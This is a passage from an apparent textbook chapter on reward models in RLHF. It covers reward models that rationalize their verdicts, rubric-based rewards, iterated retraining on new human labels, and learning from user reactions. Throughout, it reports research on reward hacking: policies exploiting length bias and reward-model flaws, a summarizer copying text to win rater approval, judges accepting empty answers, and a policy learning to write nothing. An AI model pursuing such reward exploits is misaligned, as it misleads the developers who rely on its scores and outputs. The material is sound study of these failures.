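If training rewards only the verdict, a generative reward model can pick the longer answer and then write a plausible reason for it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, measured how often this happens and trained a model to avoid it. Their model, RightDiff, reads two answers and lists the differences between them, quoting from both answers. It labels a difference material if it affects how useful the answer is, and immaterial if it concerns only length, wording or decoration. It then turns the material differences into a short rubric, compares the answers on each criterion, and picks a winner.

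To produce training examples, Chen and colleagues had a much larger model carry out these steps separately. It wrote the rubric from the question and the list of differences, without seeing the answers, which made it harder to fit the criteria to a preferred answer. The researchers threw out any example with the wrong verdict or a quotation that didn't appear in the answer. They fine-tuned the reward model on 50,000 of these examples, then used 5,000 more pairs for reinforcement learning, choosing only pairs that the fine-tuned model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

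The reward in that last stage is

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}$$

where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for the right winner and 0 for the wrong one. $K$ is the number of reasons in a reference list, and $s_{ij}$ is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the reward model's claim $i$ matches reference reason $j$. If the list has three reasons and the reward model states one fully and another half-clearly, a right verdict earns 0.5. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons. Each claim can match only one reason, and only the first $K$ claims count. Without that limit on claims, the model listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

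The researchers tested the result on pairs for which people had explained their preferences in writing. A language model converted those explanations into reference reasons.

| Training | Right verdict | Human reasons recovered | Right verdict without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 68.2% | 42.1% | 27.6% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on verdicts alone | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
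| Then reinforcement learning on verdicts and reasons | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding only verdicts made them slightly more accurate but doubled the share that were correct without matching reasons. It also raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered it on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%, as one would expect if the model had begun to rely more on style. The full method reached 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench.

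Chen and colleagues call these results state of the art, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose scalar model built on the same base, Qwen3 8B, scored 93.7% and 82.6%. Because RightDiff used far fewer pairs, the gap shows that good reasons haven't yet made up for a lack of data, not that writing reasons makes a judge worse. On RM-Bench's code pairs, RightDiff scored only 63.2%, so listing the differences between two programs didn't enable it to work out what they do.

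### Checking each step of the evaluation

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, approached the same problem by checking the model's judgment on each criterion in its rubric. Their model, STEP-GRM, writes its own criteria, decides for each one whether answer A or answer B is better or they tie, and then picks an overall winner. These judgments need checking because a model that has already chosen A can write "A" under every criterion.

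To discourage this, the researchers trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to compare two answers on a single criterion. This checker never sees the other criteria or the overall verdict, and it doesn't change while STEP-GRM trains. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + R_{\text{criteria}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where $R_{\text{criteria}}$ is the share of criteria on which STEP-GRM and the checker agree. If STEP-GRM writes "A" four times and the checker's judgments are A, A, tie and B, that term is 0.5.

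Another part of the training deals with how the model chooses criteria. STEP-GRM writes an evaluation without help, and the researchers then calculate how likely the model would be to write the same words with a good reference rubric in its prompt. Training gives more weight to the words that the rubric makes more likely. Once trained, the model works without the checker or the reference rubric.

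The test again used pairs with written human explanations. The middle column shows how well the model's criteria match the human ones, and the last column shows how often the model judges correctly on the criteria that match.

| Training | Right verdict | Criteria match | Right on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Then verdict reward only | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
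| Full method without the checker | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
| Full method without the reference rubric | 76.2% | 28.8% | 63.4% |
| Full method | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Each addition mostly improved the part it was meant to, but the full method still got about a third of the matched criteria wrong. The checker didn't need to be large. A trained one with 4 billion parameters worked as well as one with 8 billion and slightly better than an untrained one with 32 billion.

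The two papers share a first author, a pool of 109,000 pairs and their main benchmarks, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. Both also used Qwen models to write the reference reasons and to match them with the output of the reward models, which were also built on Qwen. Both teams used their reward models to choose preference pairs for DPO, and the resulting policies had length-controlled win rates only about a point higher than a policy trained with an older Skywork scalar model. Neither team used its reward model to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

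### Whether the written reason causes the verdict

A generative reward model produces its verdict after its critique, so the critique can influence the verdict. But the model also has access to both answers throughout, and it may already favor one before it starts the critique. A direct test would be to edit the critique and let the model finish. If someone changed "answer B ignores the toxins" to "answer B explains the toxins" and the model still rejected B by the same margin, that reason had not affected the verdict. Neither RightDiff nor STEP-GRM was tested this way. Their results show how well the stated reasons match human ones, but not whether those reasons affect the verdict.

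The DeepSeek experiments offer some indirect evidence about whether written reasoning affects the score. For comparison, the team trained a reward model that writes a critique and then computes a scalar score. Repeated sampling changed its critiques a lot but barely changed its scores, so the scores can't have depended much on the critiques' content. In DeepSeek-GRM, leaving out the principles lowered overall accuracy from 69.9% to 67.5%, so writing them did affect the verdicts. The comparison doesn't show whether the principles' content mattered or whether the model just benefited from writing more before it scored.

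The experiments with verdict-only rewards also suggest that a reward model's score can depend only loosely on its written reasoning, since the final verdicts improved while the judgments meant to support them got worse. The policy in training receives only the score, so an accurate score given for a bad reason does no immediate harm. The bad reason matters later, when the policy writes answers in which length or polish no longer goes with quality. It also matters to developers who read critiques to find out what their reward model is rewarding.

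### Rubrics written before the answers

A criterion that exists before any answer does can't be an excuse for preferring one of them. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write a rubric for each training prompt in advance, and then used the same rubric for every answer to that prompt. A smaller model marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, which counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. The rubric score is the weighted average of these marks. A rubric for the chicken question might look like this:

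| Criterion | Weight | "Throw it out" | "Reheat it" | Paragraphs on hygiene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user not to eat the chicken | 5 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Explains that reheating doesn't destroy the toxins | 3 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| States how long cooked meat can safely stay out | 2 | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| **Rubric score** | | **0.80** | **0** | **0.10** |

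The rubric's author, rather than the judge, has to know what a good answer contains. The judge can apply the first two criteria without any knowledge of bacteria, but it must recognize that "bin it" tells the user not to eat the chicken, and notice the word "not" in a sentence about toxins. A criterion such as "the explanation is scientifically accurate" would again depend on the judge's own knowledge. The judge will also apply any mistake in the rubric to every answer.

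A rubric also can't anticipate everything a policy might write. An answer could meet all three criteria here and then add that a small taste would do no harm. Weng and colleagues therefore had the judge give each answer an overall score as well, and they used programs to check exact requirements such as word limits. The combined reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

where $s_r$ is the rubric score, $s_c$ is the share of program checks passed, $s_g$ is the overall score on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much the overall score counts. If a prompt has no exact requirements, $s_c$ drops out and the 2 becomes 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and an overall score of 0.9, "throw it out" would get 0.85.

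The rubric alone was less accurate than the overall score. On RewardBench 2, with the same judging model, the overall score reached 80.0%, the rubric 77.0%, the two together 84.7%, and all three parts 85.1%. The gap was wider on factual questions, where the rubric reached 69.4% and the overall score 76.8%, perhaps because a list written in advance can't cover every error an answer might contain. Using an open model instead of GPT-5 to write the rubric lowered the full method's result only slightly, to 84.5%.

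The researchers then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with different rewards and otherwise identical settings. IFEval and IFBench test whether a policy follows exact instructions, and WritingBench tests its writing.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
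| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, overall score and program checks | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The full reward beat the scalar model by 5.7 points on average, but nearly all of that gain came from following exact instructions. The scalar model slightly lowered the policy's IFEval score, even though it got 95% of RM-Bench's Normal pairs right. On writing, the scalar model did better than the rubric alone and almost as well as the full reward. Rubrics therefore helped most where someone could say in advance what the answer had to contain. The judge also had 35 billion parameters and the scalar model only 8 billion, so not all of the gain can be credited to the rubrics.

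A judge given the criteria, or even the correct answer, can still misjudge a response. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that generative judges can accept text with no real content as a correct answer. They added 20,000 empty opening sentences, labeled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. On two sets of general questions, the retrained judges wrongly accepted empty texts between 0% and about 5% of the time. For one such text, a 7-billion-parameter judge's rate fell from 10.9% to 2.0%. The retrained judge still agreed closely with human verdicts on 500 ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.90.

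### What scores open-ended answers in current training

Published reports suggest that Chinese laboratories are turning to generative judges and rubrics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model itself, with voting, to give feedback on open-ended questions. Six votes raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the company reports using a generative reward model and rubric-guided training data for hard-to-verify tasks in DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026.

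The same survey lists Kimi K2, Qwen3 and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use criteria that resemble rubrics. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play cover following instructions, expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency over long conversations. But the survey describes these as criteria for data, which a developer can use to select training examples without using them to score answers during reinforcement learning.

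According to the survey, developers often document these practices only partly. The survey doesn't establish how much of the reward comes from rubrics, or whether scalar models still score some answers. All four developers are Chinese, so their reports are also weak evidence about the methods OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use for their 2026 models.

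## Retraining the reward model on new human judgments

Training will eventually lead the policy to produce answers that even a reward model with a strong grasp of language misjudges. The second main remedy, known as iterated or online RLHF, is to correct those mistakes as they appear. People compare the policy's latest answers, and developers retrain the reward model on these comparisons.

### One round of retraining

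Suppose the policy has learned to end its advice about the chicken with the reassurance that a small taste would probably do no harm. A round of retraining would go like this:

1. Developers draw pairs of answers from the current policy, often with some from slightly earlier versions for variety.
2. People compare the answers. In some pairs only one answer has the remark about tasting, and careful raters prefer the other.
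3. Developers add these pairs to the old ones and train a new reward model.
4. They train the policy against the new reward model, starting either from the current policy or from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Then they collect new pairs.

The first reward model probably saw few remarks of this kind, because the starting policy seldom wrote them.

### Why labels on current answers are worth more

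More comparisons of the starting policy's answers might not solve the problem, however many people made them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why. With unlimited data, training finds the parameters $\theta^{\circ}$ that give the lowest loss on the old answers. The policy now needs a reward model with the parameters $\theta^{*}$ that give the lowest loss on its current answers. By definition,

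$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}(\theta^{\circ}) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{now}}(\theta^{*})$$

The two sides are equal before the policy changes, but usually not afterwards, because the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. If it could, the same parameters would be best for both sets of answers.

In the earlier example about length, an answer's quality was $L - L^2/4$, where $L$ is its length in standard deviations above the starting average. Suppose the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each unit of length. Near the starting length, the best fit is to add 1 point per unit. Once the policy writes answers around $L = 3$, extra length makes them worse, and the best fit is to subtract 0.5 points per unit. Another million comparisons near $L = 0$ would leave the bonus at 1, but a few hundred near $L = 3$ would show that people prefer the shorter answer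 in that range.

A reward model trained only on the new answers would make the opposite mistake and favor answers that are too short, which is one reason to keep the old pairs. A more capable reward model could learn from both sets how human preference changes with length. Retraining therefore works better when the reward model can represent the pattern behind both sets of labels.

### Early results

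In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) compared labels collected during training with labels collected beforehand. Their policy was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In one setup, they trained the reward model before reinforcement learning began and retrained it 19 times as people labeled the policy's new answers. In the other, people labeled only the starting model's answers.

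With 60,000 labels in each case, raters preferred the summaries from the first arrangement 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news stories. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The timing made no difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful style and continuing one in a descriptive style.

The summarization results are less certain than they look, because chance differences between training runs may be nearly as large as the effect of fresh labels. On Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000 in 60% of comparisons, even though more labels shouldn't make a policy worse.

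Ziegler and colleagues also found continuous label collection hard to manage. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and the team often identified careless raters only after training on their labels. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trains.

Anthropic retrained its reward model on new human judgments while developing an early chatbot, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The team first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of answers from a 52-billion-parameter model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. It added 52,000 comparisons of answers that a reward model had selected, usually from 16 candidates. A further 22,000 included answers from trained policies, which the team updated roughly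 every week for about five weeks. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, the team used several versions of the policy at the same time to keep the answers varied.

To separate the effects of newer data and more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings. They trained the first policy's reward model on the 44,000 original comparisons and the second's on the same total, with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy. However, the quality of the raters probably improved during the project, so the later labels may also have been better.

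The newer pairs were also harder to judge. The final reward model correctly ranked 74% of the original pairs, 70% of those with selected answers, and 67% of those from the trained policies. As a policy improves, the differences between its answers become subtler, so each round is harder for the reward model.

Meta used the same approach on a much larger scale for its Llama 2 chatbot. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the policy. Before each new version, they gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers. They checked for over-optimization with a separate reward model trained on public data and found none. They suggest that the regular updates may have prevented it, but they had no version without updates for comparison.

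### Refreshed and fixed reward models compared

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, made that comparison with simulated raters. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled answers to 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds. Reward models with 70 million parameters learned from the labels, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against them.

With the first round's reward model, the true reward became negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. With fourth-round reward models, it stayed positive at that divergence, even when the model was trained only on the newest comparisons, which were as numerous as those in the first round. Fresh labels therefore helped without more data. Training on the comparisons from all four rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, but that reward model had four times as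 much data.

The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. The most reliable approach was to restart the policy each round from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization, so correcting the reward model may not repair a policy that has already collapsed. The average true reward of these continued policies did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

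The advantage of fresh labels might be smaller in ordinary training. Wolf and colleagues used a KL penalty 200 times weaker than InstructGPT's. At a KL divergence of 200, it subtracted only 0.02 points from the reward, compared with 4 at InstructGPT's setting, so their policies could drift much further. Their simulated raters also never got tired or disagreed with the gold model, which would tend to make retraining look better than it is with people.

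### New answers without new human judgments

Some developers have tried to train on the policy's current answers without paying people to judge them, most simply by having the existing reward model label them. *CroCo* (2026) compared this with labeling a fixed set of answers before training, using DPO and a Skywork reward model in both cases. With the fixed set, the policy's results rose to about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there. With new answers throughout training, they stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes the difference to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases, which no new human labels corrected.

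*LIONs* (2024) reported a better result from an earlier experiment. Adding 10,000 pairs of newly written answers to 10,000 existing pairs worked about as well as using 100,000 existing pairs. The experiment had only one round of new answers, so the policy may have had less opportunity to exploit the reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old human labels. They give each old pair a weight that depends on how likely the current policy is to write its two answers:

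$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the current policy is ten times as likely as the old one to write each answer in a pair, the pair counts 100 times as much. The researchers periodically retrain the reward model with these weights, and report that the resulting policies do better on summaries and chatbot answers than those trained with standard RLHF. But a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate the training, and the method only reweights comparisons people have already made. It can't teach the reward model to penalize the remark about tasting the chicken if no old pair includes that remark.

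Two other methods update the reward model during training without new human labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts it to the policy's current answers and reports faster training. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) trains it on pairs of answers from before and after each policy update. These pairs are reliable training data only if the update improved the policy. If the policy has just learned to add false reassurance, training on the pairs could make the reward model favor such reassurance even more.

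### Saying what is wrong

Unlike a comparison, a written comment can say what is wrong with an answer. In information theory, one choice between two answers carries at most one bit. If raters pick the better answer 75% of the time, and both answers are equally likely to be better, each choice carries only about 0.19 bits:

$$1 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 + 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.19$$

Suppose a rater writes, "Reheating doesn't destroy the toxins." If there were 1,000 equally likely things to criticize, naming the right one would carry $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, as much information as roughly 50 of those comparisons. A comment can therefore convey far more than a choice, although the figure of 1,000 is arbitrary and the model has to understand the sentence to benefit.

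Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues developed a method called imitation learning from language feedback, which trains the policy on such comments:

1. The policy writes an answer, and a person describes what is wrong with it or how to improve it.
2. A language model writes several revisions, using the original answer and the comment.
3. Another language model picks the revision that best follows the comment. For code, software tests can do this instead.
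4. Developers fine-tune the policy to write the chosen revision when it gets the original prompt. They can then repeat the process with the improved policy.

In an experiment on summaries, one round of learning from about 5,000 comments worked better than fine-tuning on summaries that people had written. It did worse than generating 64 summaries and keeping the one scored highest by a reward model trained on comparisons. Combining the two methods worked best, which suggests that the comments and comparisons provided different information.

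The method requires a model with a strong grasp of language. Only the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, could learn from the comments, which matches the team's earlier result on removing offensive words. The comments also have to be good. In a related experiment on code, people's comments identified more bugs than InstructGPT's, which were sometimes irrelevant or wrong. People also have to write a new comment for every answer they want to improve, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons can score any number of new answers.

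Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, avoid that extra work by getting written feedback from ordinary preference pairs. Their reward model reads a prompt and an answer, then writes out a corrected answer. It learns to turn the rejected answer in each pair into the preferred one, and to copy the preferred answer unchanged. Its loss is

$$-\ln P(y_w\mid x,y_l)\;-\;\ln P(y_w\mid x,y_w)$$

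The corrected text must then be converted into a reward for each token. Suppose the policy writes "Reheated chicken is safe if steaming", and the reward model's version begins "Reheated chicken is unsafe". If each word is one token, the first three match and get +1 each, while "safe" gets −1. For each later token, the reward model uses the policy's text up to that point to predict what comes next. The policy's token gets 0 if it matches the prediction and −1 if it doesn't.

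Across three tasks and two policy sizes (2 billion and 7 billion parameters), GPT-4 chose the resulting answers over those obtained with a standard scalar reward model 76.9% of the time on average. The table shows results for the smaller policy. The length column comes from a test on summarizing conversations, and the usefulness and safety columns come from a test on harmful requests. A separate reward model scored usefulness, and GPT-4 judged safety relative to the starting policy.

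| Reward | Average length | Usefulness | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 147 | −3.45 | 50% |
| Standard scalar model | 162 | −9.57 | 59% |
| Corrected text, one total score | 145 | −9.16 | 71% |
| Corrected text, score for each token | 149 | −4.14 | 88% |

In the conversation data, the preferred summary was longer 61% of the time, and only the standard reward model made the policy's summaries much longer. With the standard model, the policy learned to refuse harmful requests with little explanation. Scoring each token largely prevented the loss of usefulness, but adding the same scores into one total did not.

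When the method was run without the positive scores, the 7-billion-parameter policy learned to write nothing 86% of the time, because an empty answer can't lose points. The method also adds no new human judgments, since the reward model writes its corrections from the same pairs that a scalar model would use. All of the comparisons used language models as judges.

### What new judgments can't correct

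Retraining a reward model on new human judgments does not correct flaws that the raters miss. Even with 19 rounds of retraining, Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 summarizer copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news stories. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively, probably because they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. Their instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying. Newer labels from the same raters would have continued to reward copying.

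Anthropic's raters often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work, although they had been told that lying isn't helpful. A reward model trained on their choices would not learn to penalize invented links. More labels would help only if someone checked the links.

New labels also teach a reward model about particular answers, but they may not give it the knowledge to judge others. A rater who knows about the toxins can correct a mistake about chicken. If the policy then makes the same mistake about rice, the reward model will catch it only if it has learned something more general than which sentence about chicken to prefer. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, reward models with 160 million parameters consistently did better than those with 70 million, so retraining didn't remove the benefit of a more capable model.

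A policy's own answers also may not test what the reward model is bad at. Two of its answers rarely differ only by a missing "not", so developers may need to write such pairs themselves.

### Cost and delay

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a smaller contract for preference data that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Teams often discard much of the data in the first batches because of quality problems, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. They may have to book raters weeks in advance for subjects such as mathematics and code.

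The policy can change much faster than weekly batches of labels arrive. Touvron and colleagues trained each model for 200 to 400 steps of reinforcement learning, and a step took about 330 seconds for the largest one. A run at that size therefore lasts between 18 and 37 hours, so a policy could go through several runs while its developers waited for one batch. They must either pause training or continue with a reward model that is increasingly out of date. The labels can also become outdated if a team isn't ready to use a batch when it arrives.

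These costs lead many new projects to use feedback from language models or existing reward models instead. Lambert notes that the need for labels on a policy's own answers is not well documented, though several developers have reported gains from repeated rounds. The balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models isn't public.

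## Learning continually from the people who use the system

Paid raters usually judge answers to questions that somebody else asked. They have to guess what that person wanted, and they never act on the answer. The person who asked is better placed to judge it. For example, someone who asks about leftover chicken and gets three paragraphs on kitchen hygiene can tell at once that their question wasn't answered, and will probably ask again.

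Several research groups have therefore tried to train systems on feedback from the people who use them. People use the system, developers train it on their reactions, and people then use the new version. Some systems collect quick reactions, such as button presses. Others rely on implicit feedback, meaning signs of satisfaction or failure in what users do or say next.

But users can't always tell whether an answer was right. A person told that thorough reheating makes the chicken safe may say thanks and eat it.

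### Approval and disapproval during a game

In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2023) tested the idea in CerealBar, a game in which two players collect sets of matching cards in a shared 3D world. The leader plans what to collect and types instructions, and the follower carries them out. In this study, the leader was always a person and the follower was a neural network that could move forward or backward, turn left or right, or stop. As the follower moved, the leader could press a button at any time to approve or disapprove.

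An approval counts as +1 and a disapproval as −1. The reward for an action is the sign of the sum of the presses between that action and the next one, with a correction for human reaction time:

$$r_i=\mathrm{sgn}\sum\big\{f_j \;\big|\; w^a_i < w^f_j-d \le w^a_{i+1}\big\}$$

Here $f_j$ is a press, $w^f_j$ is when it happened, $w^a_i$ is when action $i$ started, and $d$ is 0.2 seconds. This method gave 63.1% of actions a reward. When an action had none, the researchers usually gave it the reward of the next rewarded action, if that came within eight moves. This raised the share to 82.2%, and about 7% of the rewards were wrong.

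Each rewarded action then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\Delta = c\,r\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid x,o;\theta),\qquad c=\min\left(1,\frac{\pi(a\mid x,o;\theta)}{\pi(a\mid x,o;\theta_{\text{old}})}\right)$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $o$ is what the follower could see, $a$ is the action, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ stands for the parameters at the time of the game. A positive $r$ makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The factor $c$ keeps disapproved actions from dominating the training. Suppose the follower had a 50% chance of turning left, and the leader disapproved. Once training has cut that chance to 5%, $c$ is 0.1, and the push against turning left is a tenth as strong as it would otherwise be. This is a contextual bandit method, which means that each action gets credit only for its own immediate reward. It has no reward model.

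Suhr and Artzi first trained the follower on 8,790 instructions from games between people. They then ran 11 rounds of play and retraining, which included 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions and cost about $16,000. Other workers judged a sample of the follower's actions after each round. The share of instructions it carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, though progress began to level off after the sixth round.

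Some of that gain came from people learning to give instructions the follower could handle. To measure this, Suhr and Artzi brought back the first version at the end and randomly assigned players to either it or the last version. The first version now scored 70.4% and the last one 83.6%. They attribute roughly 20% of the improvement to the players.

In a second experiment, feedback from games worked about as well as new demonstrations from an equal number of games between people. Disapproval also helped. By the fourth round, a follower trained with it reached 81.0%, compared with 76.8% for one trained without it. A follower that started out much weaker also improved, from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but players rated only 2% of its early games positively.

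The game suits this kind of learning unusually well because the leader knows what the instruction meant, sees each move as it happens, and benefits when the follower improves. The follower also chooses among only five actions, so one press gives a lot of information about what the follower should have done. With a three-paragraph answer, a single press would not identify which sentence was at fault.

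### What people do with an instruction

*Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021), an earlier study, used the same game with the roles reversed, so the system wrote the instructions and people followed them. A conventional program planned where the person should go, and a language model put the plan into words. The person's actions then showed how they had understood the instructions.

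After each instruction, the person also answered two yes-or-no questions, on whether they had followed it correctly and whether it was grammatical. Fixed rules turned all this into training examples:

- If either answer was no, the instruction became a negative example for the system's plan.
- If both were yes, it became a positive example for the route the person had taken, even when that differed from the plan.
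- If both were yes and the route matched the plan, it also became a positive example for the plan.

Suppose the system's plan is for someone to collect two red cards, but it writes an instruction that mentions only one. The person collects one card and reports having followed the instruction correctly. The instruction failed to convey the plan, but the model can still learn from it as a good description of what the person did.

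Over 14 rounds and 27,031 instructions, the share of tasks that people completed as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. People getting better with practice doesn't explain the increase, since the first version scored 45.1% when the researchers brought it back in the final round. In a shorter experiment, they dropped the two questions and used only whether people completed the task. Completion rates improved by a similar amount, so people's behavior was enough on its own.

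However, the system's vocabulary shrank and its instructions got shorter. Kojima and colleagues examined 100 faulty instructions from each of the first and last rounds, and the number that left out something necessary rose from 8 to 26. Faulty instructions had become much rarer, so instructions with these omissions rose from about 5% to 7% of all instructions. One explanation the researchers offer is that people compensated by exploring. If someone finds the right card after a vague instruction, the rules count the instruction as a success, even though the person's exploring was partly responsible. Chatbot users also compensate when they work out what a confusing answer must have meant.

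Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback can connect a model's language to the world. Their argument fits this study better than ordinary preference pairs, because reaching the right card is an event outside the text.

### Rereading old conversations

Most chatbot users don't press buttons while they read, but they do reply. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReSpect, a method that uses those replies. After a round of conversations, a model rereads them and infers from each reply whether the previous response succeeded.

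They tested it on another game, in which a person and a model see the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person knows which three to five of them are the targets and describes them, and the model has to select exactly those. The shapes are hard to describe; one, for example, could be described as a bat or a lowercase "w". Ten shapes allow 1,024 selections, so players usually build up the answer over several turns. A game fails if it isn't finished within 20 turns.

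The policy was IDEFICS2, an open model with 8 billion parameters that handles images and text, fine-tuned on 25 games between people. The original model marked each reply positive or negative. In the most successful variant, the researchers then trained the policy to repeat the actions that had drawn a positive reply and discarded the rest.

Over six rounds, with about 330 games in each, the share of games that ended with the right selection rose from 31% to 82%. The first version of the policy reached only 33% when the researchers brought it back at the end, so the players' growing experience explained little of the improvement. Pairs of people always succeeded. The policy improved more slowly on individual turns, doing exactly what a person would have done on 31% of them at the start and 53% at the end. Many games succeeded because the player corrected the policy's mistakes.

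Negative reactions had helped in Suhr and Artzi's game, but in this one, variants that also learned from them did worse, and one eventually started producing commands that the game couldn't execute. A rejected selection shows only that one of very many possible actions was wrong.

### Whether reading a reaction is easier than doing the task

ReSpect relies on the idea that a model can recognize failure at a task it can't do well. "No, undo that" means much the same whatever the shapes look like. The results support this idea within the game. The model that classified the replies received only the text of the conversation, not the images. Even so, when it marked a reply as positive, human annotators agreed that the player was satisfied, or at least neutral, more than 90% of the time, while a policy built from the same model was choosing the right action on fewer than a third of turns.

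That figure looks better than overall accuracy, which was above 60%. The researchers had told the model to lean toward "negative" when a reply sounded neutral, so it missed some real successes. A missed success only wastes an example, which does less harm in this method than a false success that teaches the policy a mistake.

Polite reactions to failure are much harder to read. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter language model write several kinds of reactions and then asked the same model whether each one expressed approval. It mistook about half of the politely unhappy reactions and about half of the sarcastic ones for approval. It also misread 16% of the messages that warmly thanked an assistant for trying after it had failed. So although reading a reaction can require less knowledge than doing the task, it still requires a good grasp of tone and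 of what people leave unsaid.

### Learning from ordinary conversations

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, studied how often chatbot users give feedback without being asked. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, they used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations.

| Type of user message | Share |
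|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with feedback or clarification | 26.51% |
| The same request repeated | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

In about a third of the follow-up messages, users say something about what was missing. Praise is 21 times less common, so a system that learned only from explicit approval would miss most of the evidence.

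Jin and colleagues used these conversations in two ways. When a user had asked for changes to an answer, a language model revised it, and the original and revised answers became a preference pair for DPO. For other requests, the policy generated 64 answers, and a reward model picked the best and the worst, guided by a summary of the user's tastes from earlier conversations. The first method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, although the users in that experiment were simulated and only pointed out which step of a solution was wrong. The second reached a win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference chatbot and the score is corrected for length.

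These results are weaker evidence for learning from users than they seem. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, the researchers replaced them with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B and kept only the users' messages. The complaints in the training data were therefore about answers that had been removed. The method with the best AlpacaEval result also got its preferences from a conventional reward model, and used the users' messages only for the requests and the summaries of their tastes.

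Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. They show the policy the user's next message and check how that changes the probability of each token in the answer it reacted to. The training signal for token $y_i$ is

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

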